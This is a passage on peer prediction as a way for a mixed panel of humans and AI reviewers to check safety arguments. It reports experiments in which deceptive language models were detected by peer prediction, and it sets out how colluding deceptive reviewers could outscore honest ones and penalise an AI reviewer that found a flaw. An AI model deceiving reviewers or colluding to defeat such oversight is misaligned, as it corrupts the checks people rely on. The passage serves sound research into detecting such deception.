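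Reviewer A cannot see reviewer B's report. If B is honest and has looked at the same step, A can best help the expert predict B's report by describing what A really found. An uninformative report leaves the estimate at 50% and scores zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honest reporting by all is an equilibrium, so nobody can gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives them a higher expected score. If beliefs differ, a similar result holds approximately for a large and varied group, but a panel of seven reviewers is not such a group.

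Peer prediction works only if the reviewers' findings are related. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, if one reviewer's findings gave no information about another's, giving the same report every time would do at least as well as reporting honestly. In the original version of peer prediction, reviewers who all wrote the same uninformative report could also earn as much as honest reviewers.

Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with asking a weaker model to judge the answers. The judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Surprisingly, peer prediction became better at detecting deception as the gap in ability widened, and it still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Their explanation is that an able expert can work out most answers alone, so another model's testimony barely changes its predictions.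 A weak expert has to rely on the testimony, so an honest report helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly, which makes the scores easier to tell apart.

This is what a panel with weak honest members would want, but the evidence comes from small models answering questions with known answers. In most of the tests, the researchers had told the deceptive models to lie. Even in the best pairings, the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive one on only about 80% of questions, so a panel would need to average over many steps. The scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics, hardly at all in the humanities, and negatively in general knowledge. They would probably be least reliable on the parts of a safety argument that a proof checker cannot check.

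Different kinds of reviewers may make the method stronger. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) considers sensors that measure soil carbon when the landowner may tamper with the sample. In its model, manipulation is detectable exactly when the sensors are diverse. If tampering shifts every reading by the same amount, the readings look like those from soil that really contains more carbon. Similarly, a misleading argument that affected enhanced, unenhanced and AI reviewers differently would leave a pattern in their reports. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, describes a version that allows members to differ. Each member ranks items and earns more when the ranking is closer to that of one randomly chosen peer. Panel members could rank the five steps they trust least, which is probably easier for an unenhanced reviewer than estimating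 the chance that the design is safe.

Collusion is the main weakness. The theorem by Qiu and colleagues covers the case where one participant lies and the rest are honest. They also tested groups of four with more than one deceptive member. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest members, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest members still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed with three.

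If the three enhanced reviewers on the example panel collude, they could form a majority on the hardest steps, even though the panel has seven members. The unenhanced members may have nothing to report on those steps, which leaves only the two AI reviewers alongside the colluders. Peer prediction would then reward the colluders for agreeing with one another and penalise an AI reviewer that had found the flaw. The panel can use low scores to decide whose work to audit, but it should never use them to dismiss an objection.
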